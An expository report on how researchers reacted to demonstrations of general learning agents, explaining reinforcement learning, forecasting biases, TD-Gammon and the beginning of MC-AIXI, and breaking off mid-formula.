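# How researchers reacted to demonstrations of general learning agents, from TD-Gammon to AutoGPT

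## What a general learning agent is, and how to judge a reaction to one

A general learning agent is a computer program that learns many different tasks with one method, without anyone rewriting it for each task. Since 1992 researchers and programmers have presented a series of programs as evidence that such agents are possible. TD-Gammon taught itself backgammon. MC-AIXI, an approximation to a mathematical theory of intelligence, learned several small games, including a simplified Pac-Man. DQN learned dozens of Atari video games from the screen, and AlphaZero mastered Go, chess and shogi from the rules alone. GPT-3, a text predictor, picked up new tasks from a few examples. In 2023 AutoGPT and BabyAGI ran a language model in a loop to pursue goals on its own.

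Each of these was a demonstration, meaning a published result or public release offered as evidence of what a method can do. Researchers have often disagreed about what such results meant for later systems, and in most cases we can now tell who was closer to right.

### How the agents work

Several of these programs use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns what actions to take from a reward signal instead of labelled examples. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, describes the setting as a cycle. The agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action, then the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. In the survey's example, an agent in state 65 takes action 2, receives 7 units and lands in state 15. It then takes action 1, loses 4 units and returns to state 65, where action 2 now earns only 5 units and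 leads to state 44. The same action gave different results because the environment is partly random. The agent is never told which action would have been best in the long run, so it has to learn this by trial and error.

The agent looks for a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. A good policy collects a lot of reward over time. Researchers usually count later rewards for less, multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the three rewards above add up to 7 − 3.6 + 4.05 = 7.45.

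A value function is a learned estimate of the future reward to expect from a situation:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here s is the starting state and E stands for the average over chance. With a value function, the agent can tell whether a move helped before the game ends. Suppose there are two gambling machines, each paying 1 or 0 with an unknown probability, and the agent has two pulls (a very small case of a problem that Kaelbling and colleagues work through). If every probability is equally likely at first, a machine that has paid *w* times in *n* pulls has a chance of (w + 1)/(n + 2) of paying next time. If the first pull paid, the agent stays with that machine and the position is worth 2/3. If it did not, the agent switches and the position is worth 1/2. The starting position is therefore worth ½(1 + 2/3) + ½(0 + 1/2) = 13/12, slightly more than the 1 the agent would average if it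 ignored the first result.

The work of filling in a table of such values grows exponentially with the number of pulls, and a table for chess would be far too large to fill in. Researchers replace the table with a function approximator, a formula that gives a value for any position, including positions the agent has never encountered. A neural network is one such formula, with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training compares the network's output with a target and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After training on many positions in which the side with an extra rook went on to win, the network will rate a new position with an extra rook highly, which may be a mistake if the opponent is about to capture the rook.

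Looking ahead can catch that sort of mistake. Tree search chooses an action by simulating possible continuations and comparing their outcomes. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces the classic design of chess programs, which combines a search function with a function that scores positions, to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Suppose a player has two moves. After move A, the opponent can choose between replies that leave the player at +5 or −2; after move B, at +1 or 0. A sensible opponent picks the reply that is worst for the player, so A is worth −2, B is worth 0, and the player should choose B. This rule is called minimax, and minimax search examines every move. Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, instead samples continuations, spends more samples on moves that look good so far, and averages the results. It deliberately skips some moves, and Plaat recalls how much that upset games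 researchers who were used to minimax.

In self-play, a program trains against copies of itself. A program that plays noughts and crosses at random will discover that taking the centre square wins more often. Its copy then takes the centre too, so both must learn how to play without it. The opponent is always about as good as the learner, and no human has to supply any games. The method needs a task that the computer can score by itself, so board games suit it.

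A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. After "The capital of France is" it should give "Paris" a high probability. Large models can also pick up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. Given "sea, mer; dog, chien; house", such a model will probably continue with "maison", even without an instruction to translate. Programmers turn a model into an agent by adding a scaffold, which is code that gives it tools, memory and a repeated cycle of planning and acting. The agent observes and acts in a cycle, as earlier agents did, but often receives no reward signal while it works.

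### Three claims in one reaction

People who react to a demonstration tend to make as many as three claims at once, about ability, reach and timing. Ability is what the system can do now. For today's agents, testers often express it as a time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person needs) that the agent completes half the time. Reach is how far the method will extend, which often depends on scaling, the improvement that comes from more computation, data or model size with the method unchanged.

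Suppose a program learns by trial and error to run the lifts in a ten-storey office, and people wait a fifth less. An engineer says that it beats the old controller and that the same method will run hospital lifts in two years. It takes twelve, so she was right about the program's ability and the method's reach but wrong about timing. Her colleague says that the program works only because office staff all arrive at nine, and that the method will never cope with a hospital. He may well have been right about why the program worked. He seemed the wiser of the two for eleven years, but he was wrong about the method's reach.

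Real forecasts can also be right about one thing and wrong about another. According to Muehlhauser (2016), a study of past AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) recalls predicting in January 2018 that the next big thing in AI would come no earlier than 2023, and that the key paper for it already existed. He counts both predictions as correct and admits he was lucky with the year, but he had no idea that the next big thing would be language models. He thinks many people go wrong by assuming that research, hype and deployment all move at the same speed.

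What a system can do now is a poor guide to how far its method can go. A 1982 article in *Fortune*, which Muehlhauser quotes, used the name "first-step fallacy" for the belief that because a simple system works, continuing the same approach will lead to a practical and intelligent one. It is no better to infer that a method is limited because it was demonstrated on a small task.

Timing is the hardest of the three to get right. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) sorts predictions into dated milestones, conditional scenarios, plans (claims that a given approach will succeed) and remarks about obstacles or the field as a whole. Claims about timing are milestones, and claims about reach are mostly plans or remarks about obstacles. The paper reports that predicted dates for human-level AI varied widely, with no convergence and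 no visible difference between experts and everyone else.

They also recommend restating a vague claim as the most reasonable version that could turn out to be false, without making it weaker or stronger to suit oneself. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 report on AI shows why. It often described some task as impossible for a "digital computer", but Muehlhauser concludes from the rest of the report that Dreyfus meant a computer programmed with the techniques of the day. Such statements have aged badly if taken literally, but they were largely correct about what those techniques could do.

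### What counts as overreacting

The word "overreaction" implies a comparison with an appropriate reaction. De Bondt and Thaler (1985) made this point about share prices in *Does the Stock Market Overreact?* and looked to Bayes' rule, the formula for how far new evidence should move a belief. If two possibilities are equally likely, and a witness who is right 60% of the time favours one of them, belief in it should rise from 50% to 60%. Going to 75% is an overreaction, and stopping at 52% is an underreaction. *Belief patterns with information processing* (2024) defines the terms similarly, but adds that someone can reason flawlessly and still overreact relative to all the information available, because they process only the first part and stop when the rest takes effort. For example, a person might read the press release and skip the results.

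People seem to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people signals of sixteen different strengths. When a signal was right less than 60% of the time, people changed their beliefs too much, and they treated the weakest signals as if they were twice as strong. When it was right two-thirds of the time or more, they changed their beliefs too little. They also gave too little weight to the number of signals. If AI researchers behave like this, we would expect them to get too excited about a single small demonstration and not excited enough about a run of solid ones. We don't know whether they do, because the experiment used abstract guesses with small stakes, although Augenblick and colleagues found a similar pattern in betting and options markets.

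In the laboratory, the experimenter knows how reliable the signal is. Nobody knew in 1992 how reliably a backgammon program indicated future progress, so nobody can calculate the correct belief and measure how far researchers were from it. Reactions can instead be judged against both the evidence from the demonstration and later events. Overreaction means expecting more, or expecting it sooner, than the evidence supported and than later events bore out. Underreaction means expecting less, or expecting it later, than both. A forecast that fails only one of these checks is neither, because it was either reasonable but wrong or unsupported but lucky.

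Knowing who turned out to be right can bias how we judge each researcher's reaction. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that carries an 8% risk of death. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died, though the physician knew the same things in both versions. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 participants, reproduced the effect.

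Baron and Hershey still allow results as evidence of a decision's quality when the judge does not know what the decision maker knew, and when there is a series of similar decisions to learn from, much as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck shows what is in it. Both conditions hold, at least in part, for AI demonstrations.

The two checks clearly disagree in a case from the early history of AI. The forecast in the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research got its name, proved wildly inaccurate, while the criticism from Dreyfus, an outsider, was largely right. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that, by every reasonable measure available at the time, the forecast should have been far more reliable than the criticism. A careful person could therefore have made the mistake of believing the Dartmouth scientists.

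Another test is calibration, which is how closely a researcher's stated confidence matches how often they are right. Of a hundred predictions made with 70% confidence, about seventy should come true. Judging calibration requires many forecasts, so one famous quotation is not enough.

### Who reacted, and where they left a record

Reinforcement learning researchers know the methods well and can tell whether a result is new. Theorists of general intelligence, who try to define an ideal agent mathematically, care more about what a method could do in principle. This report includes language researchers from GPT-3 onward. Expert players can judge a program's moves, which few computer scientists can, but have no special knowledge of whether the method will work outside their game. AI safety writers, who study the dangers of very capable systems, are mostly interested in how widely a method will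 apply and how soon such systems might arrive. Forecasters, who try to estimate dates and probabilities, share these interests. These communities overlap, and some people belong to three.

It would be a mistake to ask AI researchers today what they expected at the time, because people often misremember their predictions once they know the outcome. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, had Israeli students estimate the probability of fifteen possible results of each of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them without warning to recall their estimates. After two weeks, 67% of the students tended to remember too high a figure for events they believed had happened, and after three to six months, 84% did. Researchers asked about 1992 would be recalling expectations from decades ago.

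Dated documents, starting with papers, are better evidence, but they need to be read in the original because secondhand quotations can be wrong. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser lists enough errors in the article to make the denial believable.

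Funding shows which beliefs people backed with money, but only roughly. After a critical report by James Lighthill in 1973, the British government ended support for AI research in all but two universities. Some histories date the first "AI winter" from about then, but the historian and AI scientist Nils Nilsson dates the start of the boom years to 1975. Budgets also change for reasons unrelated to any demonstration.

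Forecasts are often too vague to score, though they should be the best record of how researchers reacted. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* reports that old long-range forecasts rarely state a confidence level or allow comparison with a simple baseline. Forecasts are easier to score when they predict a precise measure such as a chess rating, but no such rating exists for general intelligence. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) points to a 1995 textbook in which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extended the trend in chess programs' ratings since 1965 and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997.

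Dated posts on blogs and forums fill some of the gaps. Brooks sets a good standard by reviewing his 2018 predictions every January without changing their wording, which he plans to do until 2050. One weakness is that he grades himself, and Armstrong and colleagues found the inventor Ray Kurzweil's grading of his own forecasts to be very inaccurate. Public posts may also be more guarded than private opinion. In *contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant recalls a confidential talk in 2018 whose speakers wanted to take short AI timelines seriously but feared the effect of doing so openly. Nobody can check this memory, and it has all the defects described above.

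### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Reading old documents only partly corrects for hindsight bias. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* separates distorted memory from the impressions that an event was bound to happen and that one could have foreseen it. Old documents correct only the distorted memory. Muehlhauser found Dreyfus's report impressive and guesses that it would have been persuasive in 1965, but concedes that no one who knows what happened in the next fifty years can read it as a reader did then.

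The choice of cases is a more serious problem. This report covers TD-Gammon and five successors, which all became famous, and leaves out learning programs that excited one workshop and led nowhere. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows the effect of this kind of selection using 10,000 simulated observations and three forecasters. The first makes the best possible use of what anyone could know in advance, the second always gives the long-run average, and the third adds 2.5 to the best possible forecast, so it always expects something big.

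| Forecast | Average error, all cases | Average error, largest 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Best possible plus 2.5 | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The exaggerator is by far the worst of the three over all cases, but the best among the cases that turned out big. Sound forecasts also look biased when someone sorts them by result. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop, where the forecast for every item that sold nothing on a given day was too high, however good the forecasting.

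A comparison of six famous programs therefore favours an enthusiast who hailed every learning program since 1992, at least on reach, and gives no credit to a sceptic who rightly dismissed forty forgotten ones. The written record may also favour enthusiasts. Muehlhauser suggests that in the field's early decades, scientists who doubted rapid progress perhaps had less reason to write about it. The six cases can help compare people who looked at the same result in the same year and expected different things from it, but they cannot give the odds that the next demonstration will lead anywhere.

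## TD-Gammon (1992): admired, then treated as a special case

TD-Gammon is a backgammon program that learned by playing against itself. Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, described it in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (1992) and *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995). By 1995 it played almost as well as the best human players. Other researchers admired the result, but many reportedly came to believe that the method worked only in backgammon.

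In backgammon, two players roll dice to move 15 checkers each around a track in opposite directions, and the first to take all of their checkers off the board wins. A player who lands on a lone enemy checker sends it back to the start. A win counts double, as a "gammon", if the loser has not taken off any checkers.

Backgammon has more than 10²⁰ possible positions, too many to store a value for each in a table. Searching ahead is also limited, because two dice can produce 21 different rolls, each with about 20 legal moves. Every turn therefore multiplies the possibilities by several hundred, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. A good program has to judge positions well without searching deeply.

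Tesauro's previous program, Neurogammon, was a neural network that learned to do this from recorded expert games. He also gave it hand-made features, which are numbers that measure things experts think matter in a position, such as the strength of a blockade. Neurogammon won the backgammon championship at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. With TD-Gammon, Tesauro wanted to find out how well a network could do without the expert games.

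### How it learned

"TD" stands for temporal difference learning, a method that the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton described in 1988. Suppose the network estimates White's chance of winning at 50%, and one move later at 60%. The later estimate is probably better, because less of the game remains. The method therefore adjusts the network's weights to bring the earlier estimate closer to the later one.

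The full rule, TD(λ), changes the weights after every move:

Δwₜ = α (Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ) (∇Pₜ + λ∇Pₜ₋₁ + λ²∇Pₜ₋₂ + …)

Δwₜ is the change in the weights at move t. Pₜ is the network's estimate of White's chance of winning at that point, so Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ is the change in the estimate from one move to the next. The learning rate α, which Tesauro set to 0.1, keeps each weight change small. The gradient ∇Pₜ measures how strongly the estimate depends on each weight, so the weights that most influenced an estimate change the most.

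The other terms in the last bracket correct the estimates for earlier positions in the same game. λ, a number between 0 and 1, makes these corrections smaller for positions further back. Tesauro used 0.7, so a position three moves back receives 0.7³, or about a third, of the full correction.

Take a single weight on the second move of a game. Suppose the estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.60, and the gradient for this weight is 0.3 at the current position and 0.2 at the one before. The weight changes by

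0.1 × (0.60 − 0.50) × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.0044

The network will now rate both positions slightly better for White. At the end of the game, the actual result (1 if White won, 0 if Black won) replaces Pₜ₊₁. If the network gave White a 0.9 chance of winning just before a lucky roll won the game for Black, the difference is −0.9 and the weights move much further in the other direction.

The rule moves each estimate only towards the next one when λ = 0, and in effect towards the final result when λ = 1. For example, if the estimates run 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and White then wins, which counts as 1, the differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. These add up to 0.5, the gap between the first estimate and the result.

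The same network chose the moves for both sides. After each roll, the program listed every legal move and scored the positions they led to. It then picked the position with the highest score if White was moving, or the lowest if Black was. (In the full game the network had four outputs, so that it could take gammons into account.)

The network started with random weights, so it played randomly at first, and games that normally last 50 to 60 moves could run to thousands. Tesauro did not expect anything useful from training one network on the whole game and tried it only as a baseline for approaches he considered more sensible.

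### What it achieved

Tesauro's baseline experiment produced the main result. The largest network had 40 hidden units, which are the units between a network's input and its output. Its input was little more than the number of checkers at each location on the board. After 200,000 games against itself, it won 66.2% of its games against Gammontool, a program from Sun Microsystems that human experts would beat about 75% of the time. The same kind of network won 59.4% when Tesauro instead trained it on more than 15,000 positions with an expert's choice of move. The self-taught network also won half of its 10,000 games against Neurogammon. This contradicted a common view among researchers that a game program needed hand-made features to become strong.

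The network played this well even though its estimates of the chance of winning were often off by ten percentage points, and the best move may be less than one point better than the next best. The errors mostly cancelled out because the positions it had to compare were so similar. In Tesauro's example, two moves win with probabilities 0.846 and 0.840. A network that estimates these at 0.719 and 0.621 is far off but still picks the right move, whereas estimates of 0.842 and 0.843 are very accurate but lead to the wrong one.

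Tesauro thought perhaps the most encouraging finding was "good scaling behavior", meaning that larger networks with more training played considerably better. In *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”* (1998), he tested three of the 1992 networks against Pubeval, a stronger program that he had trained on expert preferences and released publicly.

| Hidden units | Training games | Games won against Pubeval |
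|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50,000 | 50.7% |
| 20 | 100,000 | 55.7% |
| 40 | 200,000 | 60.2% |

Each doubling of the network and its training added about five percentage points.

Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-made features to the input, and the program reached master level. Leading human players tested three versions. The training figures come from the survey by Kaelbling and colleagues.

| Version | Training games | Opponents | Games | Program's net points |
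|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | 300,000 | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 |
| 2.0 (1992) | 800,000 | Top players at the World Cup of Backgammon | 38 | −7 |
| 2.1 (by 1995) | 1,500,000 | Bill Robertie | 40 | −1 |

The average loss fell from a quarter of a point per game to almost nothing. Training was only part of the reason, since version 2.0 also introduced a shallow search. A few dozen games is also a small sample when dice are involved. Robertie, a former world champion, studied the program's moves as well as the score. He put version 2.1 within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans, and he would have backed it against any of them in a long session because it never got tired or careless.

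### How backgammon players reacted

Backgammon experts changed how they played three opening rolls. For about thirty years, nearly all of them had played 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 by "slotting", or leaving a checker exposed on a valuable point and hoping that the opponent misses it. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis by TD-Gammon that favoured splitting the two rearmost checkers instead. A few top players tried this and did well in tournaments. By 1995, according to Tesauro, slotting had virtually disappeared from tournament play.

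The analysis was a "rollout", in which a program plays out each candidate move thousands of times with different dice and compares the average results. TD-Gammon played both sides, so a weakness in its play could in principle have skewed the comparison. The tournament results were a more independent check.

Kit Woolsey, ranked fifth in the world in 1992, analysed dozens of TD-Gammon's games and concluded that "its positional judgment is far better than mine". He thought that chess computers were strong when they could calculate and weak in vague positions, and that TD-Gammon was the opposite. He also wrote that Tesauro had built a "smart machine" that learned from experience much as people do, though he acknowledged that it could play far more games than any person.

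### Was it the method or the game?

Machine learning researchers were more interested in whether the method would work on anything else. Tesauro wrote in 1995 that temporal difference learning might be "much more powerful than previously suspected" and reported encouraging early work by others on chess, Go and Othello. A year later, Kaelbling and colleagues called TD-Gammon's results impressive but said that no other game had produced a success close to it. They considered it an open question whether and how the success could be repeated in other domains.

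In *Why did TD-Gammon Work?* (1996), Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair of Brandeis University suggested that the program succeeded because of backgammon itself and self-play, not temporal difference learning. They tested this by replacing Tesauro's learning rule with hill-climbing, a simple method that makes random changes and keeps the ones that seem to help.

Their network had 20 hidden units and 3,980 weights, all starting at zero. In each round they added random noise to the current champion's weights to create a challenger, and the two played four games. Each pair of games used the same dice with the order of play reversed, to reduce the effect of luck. If the challenger won at least three games, they moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's. They didn't replace the champion outright because a worse player could still win by luck. Later in training they required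 five wins out of six, and then seven out of eight.

After 100,000 rounds, Pollack and Blair's network won 40% of its games against Pubeval, and their best players won about 45%. They could not repeat Tesauro's tests because they did not have Gammontool or Neurogammon. But they judged their players to be about as strong as his 1992 networks, which, if correct, means his learning rule was not essential to reaching that strength.

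Pollack and Blair also had a theory of why backgammon suited self-play so well. Self-play can fail when the two copies of the program settle into a routine, such as drawing every game, and stop exposing each other's mistakes. Backgammon has no draws, and the dice keep producing new positions. They doubted that dice were the whole explanation, because other researchers had added randomness to other games without much success. They thought it also mattered that a single roll can reverse a backgammon game until quite late, which makes it harder for the two copies to fall into a stable pattern.

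*Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, a journal version of their work, appeared in 1998, and Tesauro replied that they had got the comparison wrong. His network with 20 hidden units, almost the same design as theirs, won 55.7% of games against Pubeval, while theirs typically won 40% and had reached 45% only once. He estimated the gap at 400 to 550 points on the rating scale used in human tournaments, at least as large as the gap between an average player and a world-class one.

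Tesauro suspected that hill-climbing had found only a linear solution. A linear formula gives each feature of the board a fixed value, regardless of the other features, and adds up the values. In backgammon, though, a feature's value often depends on the rest of the board. Holding the point seven steps from the end of the track, for example, helps to block the opponent early in the game but becomes a liability once the player's other checkers have all reached home. Pubeval consists of two linear formulas, so a network that had learned anything beyond a linear strategy should have been able to beat it. When Tesauro repeated the experiment, his best score against Pubeval was 41%, and the weights stayed so small that the hidden units could only behave linearly.

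Tesauro was right that the two programs were not comparable, so the experiment did not show that his learning rule was unnecessary. But it showed that backgammon is well suited to self-play, since even random changes to a network that began with no knowledge produced a reasonable player. Tesauro had already noticed that TD-Gammon first learned a linear strategy, which alone was better than a typical human beginner's. Hill-climbing seems to have reached that stage and stopped. Neither side tried its method on a second game, so the dispute could not settle how far temporal difference learning would extend beyond backgammon.

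### Why the field turned to linear methods

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), the paper with which DeepMind led a return to neural networks, gives the usual account of what happened next. Early attempts to apply the same approach to chess, checkers and Go were less successful, and a "widespread belief" grew that TD-Gammon was a special case, perhaps because dice help a program explore and make the value function smooth. Researchers had also shown that learning with nonlinear networks could diverge, meaning that the estimates grow without limit instead of settling down. Most of the field then concentrated on linear formulas, which had better guarantees. Botvinick, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications*, also recall disappointing results outside backgammon and attribute them to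 instability, with networks that often collapsed or stopped improving.

Training can diverge because the program learns from its own estimates. Correcting one value in a table leaves the others unchanged, but the same correction in a function approximator can also shift the estimate that serves as the target.

Suppose an agent moves from position A to position B, stays there for a long time, and never receives a reward. Both positions are worth 0. An approximator with a single weight w estimates A's value as w and B's as 2w. If w = 1 and the discount γ is 0.9, the target for A is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Moving A's estimate a tenth of the way to the target raises w to 1.08, which raises the target to 1.944. The next update raises w to about 1.17, and w keeps growing forever if only A is updated. Training on the long stay in B as well would bring w back down, because B's estimate of 2w is higher than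 its target of 1.8w.

In *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) proved that the weights of a linear formula converge with probability one if the program trains on situations as often as they actually occur. If it samples them in some other way, as in the example with A and B, the weights can grow without limit.

They also built a nonlinear approximator that diverges even when the sampling is correct. It has three states, each with a true value of 0, and one adjustable number. The estimates it can produce form a spiral around the correct answer. Each target lies closer to the centre than the current estimate, but the point on the spiral nearest that target lies further out, so the estimates spiral outwards.

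This was weaker evidence against neural networks than it might sound. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy called their example "somewhat contrived", described it as "a warning rather than a ban", and said it was unclear whether neural networks could diverge at all. Their proof for linear formulas applied only to an agent with a fixed policy, so a program that changes its play as it learns, as TD-Gammon did, had no such guarantee even with a linear formula.

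Practical experience was mixed as well. Tesauro warned in 1992 that his algorithm might not converge, then found that in backgammon it always did. Kaelbling and colleagues suggest that pessimism over earlier examples of divergence may have been misplaced, because Sutton had got modified versions of those examples to converge. The warning still persisted in 2019, when Agazzi and Lu's *TD Learning with Nonlinear Function Approximation* cited the 1997 paper for a "well known" risk while discussing neural networks, a case the 1997 paper had left open.

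Linear methods were a sensible choice for researchers who wanted to prove theorems, but they usually depended on people to design good features. TD-Gammon had learned some of its features during training. When Tesauro examined the weights of his 1992 network, one hidden unit appeared to track who was ahead in the race, and another appeared to track the chances of a successful attack.

### How reasonable the "special case" belief was

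Researchers who thought backgammon was a special case could cite Tesauro himself. In 1995 he explained that the dice expose the network to a wide variety of positions. Checkers move backwards only when the opponent hits them, so even random games eventually end and give the network a result to learn from. A small change in position usually makes a small change in the chance of winning, whereas the true value of a chess position is a win, a loss or a draw. A linear strategy is also a good start in backgammon. Tesauro guessed that it would be much less useful in chess and Go, where the value of a piece depends more on the pieces around it. In those games, a linear strategy might even play worse than a beginner. He added that outside games, a program may have no simulator to give it unlimited practice.

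Researchers could try to get around most of these obstacles. Tesauro suggested randomising the starting positions or the choice of moves in games without dice, and he thought a better encoding of the board might help in chess and Go. He recommended starting with problems that a computer can simulate, such as planning a robot's route.

The idea that the method worked only in backgammon was already doubtful in 1996. The survey by Kaelbling and colleagues mentions that Zhang and Dietterich had used TD(λ) with a neural network to find good strategies for scheduling jobs in a workshop. It also describes how Crites and Barto used neural networks with Q-learning, a closely related method, to control four simulated lifts in a ten-storey building. Their controller's average squared waiting time was about 7% lower than the best alternative's and less than half that of the controller most common in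 real buildings.

A sceptic who expected no quick success in chess or Go was right, since AlphaZero did not master them through self-play until 2017. But concluding that the method would never work outside backgammon was an underreaction, because the evidence at the time did not support that conclusion and later events contradicted it. Kaelbling and colleagues left the question open, so they neither expected quick success nor ruled out wider use.

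It is harder to say how many researchers held the stronger belief. Mnih and colleagues described it more than fifteen years later and cited no source for the weak results in chess, Go and checkers. They were also proposing a return to neural networks, and their result looked more striking against a mistaken consensus. The popularity of linear methods is weak evidence too, because researchers could prefer them for their guarantees without believing that TD-Gammon was a fluke.

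Admirers' accounts can be unreliable too. All three test series that Tesauro reported ended in narrow losses for TD-Gammon, but Mnih and colleagues write that its approach outperformed the best human players, and Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that it beat the world's best. Sutton also said that AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion-level Go program, was "merely a scaling up of that process" with a new kind of search.

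Sutton's view of AlphaGo is easier to hold now than it would have been in the 1990s. Tesauro's results suggested that larger networks would play better backgammon, which might have encouraged someone to try much larger ones on harder games, but few people had the computing power. Training time grew with the square of the number of weights, and the network with 40 hidden units had taken two weeks to train on an IBM workstation. At that rate, a network ten times as large would have needed nearly four years.

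## MC-AIXI (2009): a theory of general intelligence plays Pac-Man

MC-AIXI is a program that used one method to learn nine small tasks, including a simplified Pac-Man, without knowing their rules. It approximates AIXI, the theorist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. TD-Gammon had played a single game very well, but researchers were unsure whether its method would work on anything else. MC-AIXI's tasks were far easier than expert backgammon, but its designers built it to learn any task.

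A first version circulated in 2009, and *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) gave the full account. The team included Hutter and David Silver, and Silver later led DeepMind's work on Go.

### The AIXI equation

AIXI has to act well in any environment that a computer program could simulate, without knowing which environment it is in. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line. With the ranges of the sums and maximums in brackets, it is:

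aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q)

Here a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards, k is the current step and m is the last step of the agent's life. The equation is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that might be generating the environment. The last sum includes only programs that output exactly these observations and rewards when a universal computer runs them with the agent's actions as input, so it excludes any program that contradicts the agent's past experience. Each remaining program has weight 2^−ℓ(q), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. Ray Solomonoff proposed this preference for short programs in 1964 as a general method of prediction.

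The square bracket adds up the rewards from now until the end. Each Σ to its left averages over what the environment might do next, and each max picks the best action at that point. The calculation resembles minimax, with chance in place of the opponent.

AIXI gives simpler explanations more weight but still takes account of the others. Suppose it is on its last step and can either press a button or do nothing, which gives a reward of 0. To keep the sum short, suppose also that only two programs fit its history. Pressing gives a reward of 1 if the 10-bit program is the true one and −10 if the 13-bit program is. The shorter program gets eight times the weight of the longer one, so the expected reward for pressing is 8/9 × 1 − 1/9 × 10 = −2/9, and AIXI does nothing.

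Such an agent would learn quickly. If the shortest program for the environment is K bits long, the squared errors in AIXI's predictions add up to at most K × ln 2 on average, however long it runs. For a 1,000-bit environment the limit is 693, or less than 0.0007 per step over a million steps.

No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs. Some of them run forever without producing anything, and no general method can identify which. Hutter's 2012 article called AIXI "limit-computable", meaning that a program could keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that AIXI is not limit-computable. One reason is that two actions can be exactly equally good, and such a program can't always detect the tie. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best can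 be computed in the limit, given a suitable definition of long-run reward. That makes it reasonable to try to approximate AIXI, but it doesn't limit how long a good approximation would take to run.

### Predicting with context trees

MC-AIXI predicts using context tree weighting, a data compression method from 1995, instead of the sum over all programs. The method predicts the next bit of a sequence from the bits just before it. A single context tree is a rule for how far back to look. In one example from Veness and colleagues, the tree uses the last bit and, if that is a 0, also the bit before it. After 1110, the tree therefore uses the last two bits, 10, and gives a 0.3 probability that the next bit is a 1.

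The method learns these chances by counting. If a context has preceded *a* zeros and *b* ones so far, the estimated chance of a one is (b + ½)/(a + b + 1). The method then averages the predictions of every tree up to a fixed depth, giving more weight to trees that are simple and have predicted well.

Suppose two trees start with equal weight and predict the sequence 0 1 0 1 0, with the first 0 given. The first tree ignores the past, and the second uses the previous bit. The first gives the remaining four bits a probability of 0.023. The second gives them 0.141, six times as much, so it now has 6/7 of the weight. It puts the chance that the next bit is 1 at 5/6, since a 1 has followed 0 both times, while the first tree puts it at ½. The weighted average is 11/14, or about 79%.

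The number of possible trees grows so fast with depth D that averaging them one by one would take time proportional to 2^(2^D). Context tree weighting computes the same average in about D steps per bit, because all the trees share one set of counts. Veness and colleagues adapted it to use the agent's own actions as context without trying to predict them.

AIXI could in principle discover any pattern that a program can produce, but MC-AIXI could find only patterns that show up in the last D bits of its history. In Pac-Man, D was 96 and each move took up 26 bits (2 for the action, 16 for the observation and 8 for the reward), so the agent predicted the game from fewer than four past moves.

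### Planning by simulation

AIXI also considers every possible future, which is infeasible even for short plans. Pac-Man has four actions and 65,536 possible observations, so there are about 5 × 10²¹ futures four moves ahead, without counting different rewards. MC-AIXI samples these futures with Monte Carlo tree search, using the context trees to simulate how the environment would respond.

At each decision in a simulation, the search picks the action with the highest value of

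average reward + C √(ln T / Tₐ)

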